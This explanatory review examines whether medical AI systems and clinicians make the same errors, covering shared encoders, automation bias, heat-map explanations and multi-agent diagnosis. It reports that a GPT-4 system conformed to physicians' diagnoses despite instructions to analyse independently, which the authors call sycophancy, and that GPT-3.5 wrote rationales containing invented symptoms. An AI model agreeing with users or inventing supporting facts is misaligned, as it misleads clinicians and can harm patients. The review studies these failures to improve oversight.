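Developers of medical imaging systems often start with an encoder, a network that someone else has trained to turn images into numerical features. They then add a smaller network that turns those features into an answer. Two products with different names may therefore contain the same encoder.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, tested whether models that share an encoder tend to do well and badly on the same images. They took 11 public encoders and trained four small networks on top of each. The resulting models outlined polyps in the bowel, a chamber of the heart, brain tumours, and the optic disc and optic cup at the back of the eye. They scored each outline from 0 (no overlap with the reference outline) to 1 (perfect overlap). For pairs of models that shared an encoder, or used two encoders from the same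 release, the average correlation between scores was 0.87 to 0.96, depending on the task. For other pairs it was 0.23 to 0.68.

They also estimated how many independent models a group is worth:

effective number = M / (1 + (M − 1) × ρ),

where M is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their failures. A failure here is a score in roughly the lowest third for that task. Four models that never fail together more often than chance predicts are worth four, and four that always fail together are worth one. Groups of four models with different encoders were worth 2.9 on average for the optic disc, but only 1.6 for polyps. Choi and colleagues caution that this is a statistical equivalent and not a literal count.

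Models with different encoders can also become more alike during training. When Choi and colleagues trained the encoders themselves on the optic cup images, the correlation between models with different encoders rose from 0.31 to about 0.6, and the effective number of independent models among four fell from 2.4 to about 1.7. For polyps, the effective number hardly changed. So a hospital can't assume that two products are independent because their developers started from different encoders.

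TotalSegmentator and MRSegmentator, two released programs that outline organs in the abdomen, are a more realistic example. On 60 CT scans, the correlation between the two programs was 0.98, almost as high as the correlation between two versions of MRSegmentator. MRSegmentator's developers had trained it partly on outlines made with the help of TotalSegmentator.

Image difficulty doesn't seem to explain why models with a shared encoder fail together. Choi and colleagues estimated how hard each image was from the scores of other encoders, and the extra similarity remained after they adjusted for difficulty. But a score in the lowest third means a poor outline, which may not harm a patient, so these figures don't measure how often two systems would miss the same disease.

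### What physicians catch that language models miss

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with language models on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise diagnosis. Physicians had given 40,762 answers, each with one or more possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, received the same case descriptions and each listed the five most likely diagnoses.

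On average, a physician left the correct diagnosis off the list in 49% of cases. Depending on the model, the models left it off in 34% to 54%. The published ranges are enough to work out the shared misses for the models at each end:

| | Model with the fewest misses | Model with the most misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model missed the diagnosis | 34% | 54% |
| Share of those in which a physician listed it | 30% | 38% |
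| Cases in which both missed it | 24% | 34% |
| Expected if errors were independent | 17% | 26% |

Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases and in 30% of those the best model missed, so a physician's second opinion would have supplied the missing diagnosis in some of the model's failures. The lower rate in those cases means that many of the same cases were hard for both. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicians, who could stop after one diagnosis while the models always gave five.

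Zöller and colleagues then merged the lists. They scored each diagnosis 1/r, where r is its place on the list, multiplied by a weight for the accuracy of the physician or model that proposed it. The five models together did better than 85% of the physicians, yet adding a single physician improved the result. A weaker diagnostician can help a stronger group only by knowing some answers the group lacks, and Zöller and colleagues conclude that people and language models make different kinds of errors.

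Part of the gain comes from asking more than one reader. In an earlier study of cases from the same platform, *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) found that the merged lists of as few as two physicians were more accurate than individual physicians. Zöller and colleagues found that adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Those models were also more accurate than the average physician, so this result alone doesn't show that their errors were more independent.

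Written cases, or vignettes, leave out one source of shared error. Whoever writes a vignette already knows the diagnosis and decides which symptoms and test results to include. In a hospital, someone has to think to ask for that information. If the doctor who admits a patient with malaria never asks about recent travel, the trip won't be in the notes, and a colleague who reads them and an AI that analyses them may both miss the diagnosis.

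All five models are also out of date. Newer models probably miss fewer of these diagnoses, but the study can't show whether physicians would still catch a third of the ones those models miss.

### Who is right when a radiologist and an AI disagree

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had breast cancer. They read every case alone and then, at least a month later, with a commercial AI that displayed a heat map and a risk score. Goh and colleagues counted how often each was right when a radiologist and the AI disagreed, but not how often both were wrong.

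Their other figures make it possible to fill the gap. The counts of disagreements fit the radiologists' results with the AI's help: for consultants, senior residents and junior residents alike, they imply that the AI missed 51 of the 250 cancers and wrongly flagged 23 of the 250 other women. With the results of the unaided readings, the number of cancers missed by the AI would differ from group to group, which is impossible because the AI analysed the same images each time. The last two rows of the table follow from this calculation:

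| Number of readings | 4 consultants | 4 senior residents | 9 junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist missed a cancer | 157 | 215 | 502 |
| Only the AI missed a cancer | 66 | 60 | 97 |
| Only the radiologist raised a false alarm | 17 | 23 | 58 |
| Only the AI raised a false alarm | 79 | 82 | 181 |
| Both missed a cancer | 138 | 144 | 362 |
| Both raised a false alarm | 13 | 10 | 26 |

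Consultants missed 20% of the cancers that the AI had found and 68% of those that it had missed. Some cancers may be hard for everyone to see, or the AI's low score may have reassured the consultants. These counts can't distinguish between the two explanations because the consultants saw the AI's output, but the same breakdown for the unaided readings could.

The first row of the table also shows that a heat map doesn't always stop a consultant from missing a cancer. In 157 readings, the AI correctly flagged a cancer and its heat map showed the consultant where to look, but the consultant still answered that there was no cancer.

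AI and radiologists may tend to miss different cancers, which would support pairing them. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 breast cancers on which another commercial AI and radiologists had disagreed. The 15 that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for the 11 that radiologists missed. However, several radiologists had read each mammogram, and a cancer counted as missed by humans if even one of them missed it. Because the study included only cases of disagreement, it also can't show how many cancers the AI and the radiologists both missed.

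### Why a sample full of cancers misleads

Researchers often include a far higher proportion of diseased patients than a clinic would see, because otherwise they would need many thousands of cases to study a few dozen cancers. This practice, called enrichment, changes who appears to be right when an AI and a clinician disagree. In the Singapore study, the AI was right in 174 of its 319 disagreements with consultants (55%).

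Suppose instead that five women in 1,000 have cancer, and that consultants and the AI make each kind of error as often as they did in the study. They would disagree about 97 of the 1,000 women, and the consultant would be right about 79 of them, or 82%. If a hospital followed the AI in every disagreement because it had been right in most of those in the study, the hospital would recall about 79 healthy women whom the consultant had cleared, and find less than one cancer that the consultant had missed.

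The way Goh and colleagues selected mammograms probably makes shared misses look rarer than they would be in a clinic. They included a cancer only if a biopsy had confirmed it within three months of the mammogram, and the original radiologists had graded 248 of the 250 as suspicious or highly suggestive of cancer. The sample therefore contains hardly any cancers that doctors had overlooked at first, which are the ones a second reader most needs to catch. The study also excluded poor-quality mammograms.

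### Rectal cancer and 35 matching answers

In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to show the value of agreement between an AI and radiologists. Both judged from CT scans whether the tumours of 46 patients had grown through the muscle of the bowel wall, which helps doctors decide whether to give chemotherapy or radiotherapy before surgery. Pathologists' findings from examining the tumours after surgery served as the reference standard. The AI and the radiologists agreed about 35 patients, and the paper reports that 33 of those answers were correct.

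That number doesn't fit the rest of their results. The radiologists were right about 38 patients and the AI about 37, or 75 correct answers in total. Only two answers were possible, so exactly one reader was right in each of the 11 disagreements. The other 64 correct answers came from cases where the readers agreed, two for each patient, so the radiologists and the AI were both right about 32 patients and both wrong about three.

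If their errors were independent, one or two shared errors would be expected, so three is weak evidence that they coincide more often than chance would predict. The result is also weak evidence that matching answers are safe to rely on, because with so few patients, the true share that are wrong could be anywhere from 2% to 23%.

At least two of the three shared errors must have overestimated how far the tumour had grown, because the radiologists underestimated it only once. In an ordinary clinic, such overestimates might lead to chemotherapy or radiotherapy that patients didn't need. Tsai and colleagues suggest an MRI scan when the AI and the radiologist disagree, much as Kempt and Nagel would call in a second physician. But none of these three patients would get a scan, because the AI and the radiologist agreed.

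### Seven radiologists and one AI

Readers can also agree because they have all seen the same AI's output. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones fragile. Seven radiologists looked for fractures in 107 X-ray examinations, first alone and then, at least eight weeks later, with a commercial AI that draws boxes around suspected fractures. A 2023 comparison had ranked this AI ahead of other commercial fracture tools, but its developers had not trained it specifically for children with fragile bones. In this study it was correct on 75% of examinations, compared with 83% for the average radiologist.

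With the weaker reader's help, the radiologists still improved:

| Average for the seven radiologists | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct examinations | 83% | 91% |
| Kappa between radiologists, per examination | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| False fracture findings | 59 | 36 |
| Missed fractures, out of 206 | 41 | 47 |

Kappa rises when readers become more accurate, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the radiologists had started to copy the AI. Independent readers with these sensitivities and specificities would have had a kappa of about 0.42 in the first round and 0.65 in the second, a rise of 0.23. The actual rise was 0.22, so better accuracy could account for all of the extra agreement at the level of whole examinations.

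The results for individual fractures are less reassuring. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms because they withdrew many findings that the AI had not marked, but 46% of these withdrawals were wrong. The AI missed all three fractures near one boy's knee and hip, and some radiologists withdrew fractures they had correctly identified. Kappa for individual fractures rose by 0.13, but the change in accuracy would explain a rise of only about 0.08. The rest may come from errors that the radiologists adopted from the AI.

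On 86 occasions, at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI in readings they made before seeing its output, and they were right on 76. Agreement among seven radiologists is strong evidence when they have not influenced one another, but it is weaker once they have all seen the AI's boxes. A hospital that wants one radiologist to check another should therefore have at least one of them read the case before seeing the AI's output.

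The study had no group that read the X-rays twice without AI, so some of the improvement and some of the agreement may have come from a second look at the same images.

### Language models that discuss a case

Some developers use several copies of a language model to play specialists who discuss a patient and reach a joint diagnosis. These copies, called agents, read one another's answers, so they don't give second opinions in the strict sense. Discussion could still help if the agents went back to the evidence when they disagreed.

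Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, looked for signs of this in six such systems. They first read hundreds of transcripts and drew up a list of ten ways in which a discussion can go wrong. Then they had an AI auditor search for these failures in 14,400 test cases, using questions from six medical datasets, some with images. The auditor found these failures, among others:

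| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their first views instead of rechecking the evidence | 98.42% |
| The final answer gives weight to an agent's role over the evidence | 28.76% |
| An agent states a fact or describes a finding without support in the case | 16.63% |
| The final answer combines arguments that contradict one another | 5.48% |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% |

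The first figure overstates the problem because it includes every case where the failure occurs at any point in the discussion, and an agent that was right from the start does no harm by repeating itself. But the figure suggests that a second or third round of discussion seldom adds an independent check.

By contrast, the 5.11% figure probably understates how often a majority suppresses a correct minority when there is one. It is a percentage of all cases, including those in which every agent was right or every agent was wrong. Among cases with a correct minority, the rate must be higher. These disagreements are the most useful ones for a doctor, and a system that prints a single joint answer hides them. MEDLEY displays minority views to prevent this.

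The joint diagnoses were not reliably better than a single model's. Discussion improved accuracy in some tests but lowered it in many others, where the single model was already strong.

The auditor also made mistakes. Medical experts checked 200 of the failures it reported and rejected 48. They also checked 200 cases in which it found no failure and disagreed with it about six. The percentages in the table are therefore approximate.

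### When the reference standard is wrong

All these counts assume that the reference standard is correct. Where it is wrong, two readers who are both right will appear to share an error. Suppose two readers each judge 95% of 1,000 scans correctly and err independently, and the reference standard is wrong about 40 of the scans. The readers actually share two or three errors. But they will both be right about roughly 36 of the 40 scans with a wrong reference, and those will be counted as shared errors too. The study will report about 38 shared errors, about five times as many as expected from independent readers with the same apparent error rates.

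Shared errors can also go uncounted if the people who set the standard have the same blind spots as the readers. In the study of fragile bones, the standard was the joint opinion of two experienced paediatric radiologists, although they had information the seven readers lacked, such as earlier X-rays.

An AI makes a poor reference standard because it can accept wrong answers that it would have given too. Kim and colleagues used some language models to grade others and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself for this reason.

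Even a biopsy depends on a pathologist's reading of a slide. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists agreed on 75% of breast biopsies, but on only 48% of those with atypia (abnormal cells that are not clearly cancer). Biopsy is therefore least reliable as a reference standard for borderline cases, which radiologists and AI systems are also most likely to get wrong.

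Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians had judged whether an AI's answer to a health question met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and differences in strictness between them explained hardly any of this. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the question was ambiguous or left out important context as when nothing was uncertain. The odds were no higher when the uncertainty lay in medicine itself. Missing context explained only a small part of the disagreement, but researchers can reduce that part by giving the people who set the reference standard the patient's full history and later test results.

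## Experiments on explanations and human review

In human review, a clinician usually sees the AI's answer before deciding, so she may adopt its mistakes. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving clinicians advice that is deliberately wrong in some cases. Some experiments also vary whether the advice comes with an explanation.

A good explanation should make clinicians more willing to accept correct advice and less willing to accept wrong advice. Average accuracy can hide a failure to do the second. Suppose a radiologist working alone is right about 75% of scans, and an AI about 80%. Without an explanation, she accepts the AI's answer on 70% of scans and uses her own reading on the rest. A heat map persuades her to accept the answer on 90% of scans, whether or not it is right:

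| | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI is right | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Right when the AI is wrong | 22.5% | 7.5% |
| Right overall | 78.5% | 79.5% |

She is right slightly more often overall but catches only a third as many of the AI's errors. An experiment that used only correct advice would produce only the first row. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges this limitation. It can't show whether its explanations would have helped anyone reject bad advice.

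### A biased model that reveals its bias

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested AI explanations using deliberately flawed models. As The Hospitalist describes the design, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part. Each saw nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

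Compared with the baseline, accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points with an ordinary model and its explanations but fell 11.3 points with the biased models. Explanations did not prevent that drop.

This was a favourable test for explanations because they could reveal the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some explanations showed that the AI was relying on low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Clinicians were shown these explanations and still followed the AI's advice.

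One possible reason is that each clinician saw only a few cases, perhaps too few to notice a pattern. The experiment is therefore evidence against using such explanations to catch an error in a single case, but it doesn't test whether they help an auditor who looks at many images.

### More trust without more accuracy

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction plus a heat map. The first increase was statistically significant, but the second was not. If every neurosurgeon read every scan, the heat map added about seven correct answers in 875 readings. These are averages over all scans, so heat maps could have helped when the AI was wrong and done harm when it was right, or the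 reverse.

The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias, and some of those did not measure diagnostic accuracy. In the most rigorous study, 118 people without medical expertise each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than the other participants. In another study, 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for understandability and trust, but such ratings don't show whether an explanation improves diagnoses.

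*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) tested a system that marked the features behind its diagnosis and named them in terms that dermatologists use. Compared with the same AI without explanations, it increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but not their accuracy. The added confidence could do harm if it makes a dermatologist less likely to ask a colleague about a doubtful mole.

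The form of the explanation matters too. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues gave physicians AI advice on chest X-rays, explained either by marking the suspicious area on the X-ray or by showing an example image from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the marked area were more accurate than those who saw an example image. They also spent less time considering the advice, which is efficient when the advice is correct but gives them less chance to catch errors.

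*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for people without medical training. In the study, 4,302 online workers classified excerpts from radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw an explanation. Explanations improved performance. Participants whose first impression was wrong were more likely to correct it if the AI explained its answer, even when that answer was also wrong.

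Genc and colleagues had predicted this from research on weak arguments. People may find a claim less convincing with a poor reason than with none, so someone who agrees with an AI may begin to doubt their shared answer after seeing the AI's poor reason for it. If clinicians reacted this way, explanations could help them notice false confirmations. In Rosenbacke's experiment, however, explanations almost never had this effect on physicians. Confidence may explain the difference. Genc and colleagues found that explanations helped more when people were unsure of themselves, and a specialist reading a scan in her own field is probably surer than an online worker reading a radiology report.

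### Written rationales from language models

A language model can give its reasons in full sentences, which are easier to follow than a coloured patch. But it can also write a fluent justification for a diagnosis that it did not make. Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023), in *Deciphering Diagnoses*, had GPT-3.5 do exactly this. They gave it patients' complaints and the diagnoses that the patients' doctors had entered in the records, and told it to explain why the two matched. Three other doctors then judged whether each diagnosis was a valid hypothesis, first with the explanation and later without it. The explanation sometimes made a difference:

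| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the diagnosis only with the explanation | 38 | 39 | 48 |
| Accepted the diagnosis only without it | 11 | 17 | 7 |

Altogether, the doctors accepted 125 diagnoses only with the explanation and 35 only without it. They always saw the explained version first, which may have affected their later answers. Most of these diagnoses were probably reasonable, so the experiment doesn't show that the explanations led doctors to accept wrong ones. But the model would have been just as likely to justify a wrong diagnosis, because its instructions didn't include checking whether the diagnosis was right.

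The doctors also found it hard to judge the explanations. In cases where all three accepted the diagnosis, at least two of them found errors in 5% of the explanations, and at least one found errors in 30%. A member of the research team with medical training then studied 40 flawed explanations closely and found invented symptoms in 24, twice as many as the doctors had reported. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer models probably invent symptoms less often.

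Rationales can help when they state a fact that a clinician can check. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, describe a physician who noticed that the AI had said a patient had a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold. The AI withdrew the claim when the physician pointed this out. A diagnosis without a rationale would have hidden the mistake. A clinician can catch an error this way only if it is in a stated fact. A rationale that lists the patient's symptoms correctly but omits the disease that best explains them contains no false statement.

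### Automation bias in experiments and on the ward

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where pilots sometimes trusted automated systems over other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, regards an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of its size in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the images look, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

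| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists then rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. A hospital that relies on human review therefore needs to know how experienced its reviewers are, and it can't judge them by their results on cases the AI gets right.

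The same pattern appears in autism diagnosis, which depends less on images. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when a support system suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. They tended to be more confident with the system than without it, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). Their confidence did not depend on whether the system was right, so a colleague could not have used that confidence to tell which diagnoses needed checking.

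Automation bias can also harm patients outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the false reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The clinicians could have checked the readings against the tracings, so the harm didn't depend on the system being a black box.

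### Wrong advice after 20 hours of training

Training is an obvious remedy. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians were offered recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

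| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. Only half the cases contained an error, so if performance on the others was unaffected, physicians' reasoning scores fell by about 28 points on each affected case. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors.

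However, automation bias doesn't account for all of the loss, because the trial compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. A physician who spotted all three errors and ignored them would still have had less help than a colleague in the other group. The trial would have needed a group that worked without ChatGPT to separate the two effects. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

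A follow-up trial tested a warning in place of more training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians diagnosed six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a rating for each recommendation, shown with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

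The traffic light is in effect a second opinion from other AI systems. It shows physicians when to look harder but not why, so the trial is direct evidence that a safeguard other than an explanation can help them catch errors. The same group also received the general accuracy figure, which may have contributed to the result.

But the trial probably overstated the benefit of the traffic light. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, and there was no particular reason to expect the three rating models to make the same ones. Kim and colleagues found that when a language model makes a mistake of its own, other models often make it too. If ChatGPT mistakes a rare disease for a common one and the three rating models do the same, the physician will see a green light on a wrong diagnosis. Repeating the trial with errors that ChatGPT actually makes would show how much of the benefit remains.

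### When clinicians ignore good advice

Human review can also fail because clinicians give the AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, about an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was better than 78% of them on one standard measure, yet its help did not improve their accuracy on average. Rajpurkar's team called this automation neglect. AI help worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's prediction was high-confidence, and it did harm when the AI's prediction was uncertain.

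*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar result from a 2024 trial, which randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose vignettes with or without the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

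These results don't contradict the experiments on automation bias. A clinician may follow an AI's wrong advice on a case she finds hard, and ignore its correct advice on a case where she is confident but mistaken. Reminding her that AI makes errors may reduce the first problem but worsen the second. She needs some way to tell good advice from bad, such as an explanation that looks different when the advice is wrong, or an independent warning.

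Rajpurkar would divide the cases instead. The AI would handle the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would handle the rest, getting the AI's help only when they were unsure. This would prevent an uncertain AI from misleading a confident radiologist. But no clinician would look at the cases where the AI is confident but wrong, so the hospital would need outcome monitoring to find them.

### Who answers first

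Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters if the clinician or the AI answers first. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the clinician's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. Seventy US physicians took part, almost all of them internal medicine specialists. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then entered their answers into the system and could revise them after seeing its analysis.

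| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing any AI output | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revision | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points or more. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. Among physicians who answered first, this part of the score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis. No group reconsidered its cases without AI, so some of the gains may have come simply from reconsidering.

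Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial, which used the same vignettes, to how their system structured the work. This may be right, but the participants also differed. In the earlier trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one.

The results don't show that it is safer for the AI to go first. The AI did well on these vignettes, and nobody inserted errors. A physician who copied its answers without reading the case would have scored about 87%, so any arrangement that encouraged copying would have looked good, whereas in Qazi and colleagues' trial copying would have lowered physicians' scores.

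While running the trial, the session leader noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analyses seemed to follow what the physicians had written. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes how the team checked this. They took 29 cases in which a physician had entered three diagnoses before the AI responded, and counted how often all three appeared in the AI's list. As a control, they compared physicians' initial diagnoses with 29 AI analyses of the same vignettes from the other group, in which the AI had not seen a physician's answer.

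| | AI had seen the physician's answer | AI had not seen it |
|---|---|---|
| AI listed all of the physician's diagnoses | 48% | 3% |
| AI listed all of the physician's next steps | 52% | 24% |

The 48% represents 14 of 29 cases, and the 3% represents one of 29. The comparison is small, and the team planned it only after seeing the transcripts, but the difference in diagnoses is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI had been instructed to complete its analysis before considering the physician's. Everett and colleagues connect the result with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train these models partly on human ratings, and people may rate agreement more highly than contradiction.

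The comparison doesn't show that the AI's answers became worse. If a physician names a plausible disease that the AI would have left out, adding it to the list may be sensible. But the physician can then no longer treat its presence on the list as confirmation of their own suggestion.

### Two ways to lose independence

Amoei and colleagues describe two ways in which a clinician and a language model can stop being independent. The clinician may defer to the model, as in Qazi and colleagues' trial, or the model may conform to the clinician, as in Everett and colleagues'. An example shows that both have the same effect on safety. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each misread 100 of 1,000 scans, with independent errors. Then suppose that one of them copies the other's answer on 40% of scans, chosen without regard to who is right:

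| | Independent | One copies the other on 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 10 | 46 |
| Only the radiologist wrong | 90 | 54 |
| Only the AI wrong | 90 | 54 |

Each is still wrong about 100 scans, so a hospital that tracked only their accuracy would not notice that false confirmations have become more than four times as common. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, a second physician would now see 54 of the radiologist's 100 errors instead of 90. The figures are the same whichever of the two copies the other.

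To limit deference, Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgement before seeing the model's, or at the same time. A physician may still abandon a correct diagnosis afterwards. Rosenbacke's physicians also gave their own answers first, and the AI still led some of them to change correct ones. But the hospital would have a record of the physician's own judgement and could send the case to a colleague if the AI's answer differed.

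To limit conformity, the hospital has to keep the clinician's answer from the model. Everett and colleagues' system shows that telling a model to ignore information may not be enough. In the opening case, the hospital could run the AI on the head scan before the radiologist writes her report and hide the result until she has finished. This is easy with an AI that receives only the scan, but harder with a language model that receives the patient's notes, because the notes may say "probable migraine, scan to exclude a bleed". The model could then conform to the referring doctor even though nobody asked it to review his opinion.

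Having physicians answer before the AI also takes more time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who followed the instructions to do so spent an average of 723 seconds on each case, about a minute and a half longer than the 631 seconds spent by those who saw the AI's analysis first.

### Whether a reviewed AI is better than an AI alone

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of studies in which clinicians worked with language models. In studies that compared clinicians alone, a model alone and the two together, clinicians with a model did not always do better than the model alone. In the three studies that measured time, clinicians took an average of 0.4 minutes longer with a model, but the true difference could be anywhere from about four minutes less to five minutes more. Models improved the quality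 of documentation, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

Adding a clinician can make an accurate model's answers worse because she may overrule correct answers as well as wrong ones. Let p be the share of cases the model gets right, c the share of its errors that she corrects, and h the share of its correct answers that she replaces with wrong ones. The accuracy of the two together is then

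p × (1 − h) + (1 − p) × c,

so review improves accuracy only if (1 − p) × c is greater than p × h. If the model is right in 90% of cases and the clinician corrects half of its errors, she must spoil fewer than 5.6% of its correct answers. If the model is right in 98% of cases, the limit is about 1%. As models improve, review becomes less likely to raise average accuracy unless clinicians overrule them more selectively.

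A hospital may still have good reason to keep a reviewer. The few errors she corrects may be the most dangerous ones, and someone has to be accountable for the decision. But the formula and most of the scores in these experiments give all errors equal weight. A study would have to weight errors by the harm they cause to show whether a reviewer who lowers average accuracy still makes patients safer.

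The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that having a human check AI assumes that people will review effectively and consistently, which isn't always true. A hospital could test its own reviewers, for example by inserting known errors into practice cases and counting how many they correct.

### What vignettes can't show

Almost all of these experiments used selected cases, and most used written ones. They may exaggerate automation bias or understate it, for several reasons.

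Errors were much more common in these experiments than they should be in a hospital. Physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study received serious errors in half of their cases, and radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study received errors in 12 of 40. Frequent errors give clinicians more chances to become suspicious. If a system is wrong about one case in 50, a doctor may see a long run of good advice before the first mistake and be less prepared for it. The researchers also chose which errors to insert, and these may be harder or easier to spot than the ones a system would make by itself.

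Participants in Everett and colleagues' experiment also had time to think. They spent more than ten minutes on a case and were told to put quality before quantity. A radiologist with a long list of scans, or a doctor on a night shift, may check an AI's answer less carefully. But a physician with a real patient has a reason to look again that participants lack, because a mistake could hurt someone. She may also fear that a court will blame her for rejecting correct advice, as mock jurors did in the missed-bleed experiments, and so defer to an AI that she thinks is wrong.

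The volunteers may also be unusual. Before Everett and colleagues' trial, 91% of participants were open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning. Doctors who dislike AI probably defer to it less and ignore its good advice more.

Vignettes also fix the information in advance, so they can't show how an AI's suggestions affect what a doctor asks. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that listened to consultations and made suggestions while the physician was still questioning the patient. If such an AI suggests migraine early on, the physician may never ask about a fall. Her diagnosis would then not be independent of the AI, even if she recorded it before seeing the AI's final answer.

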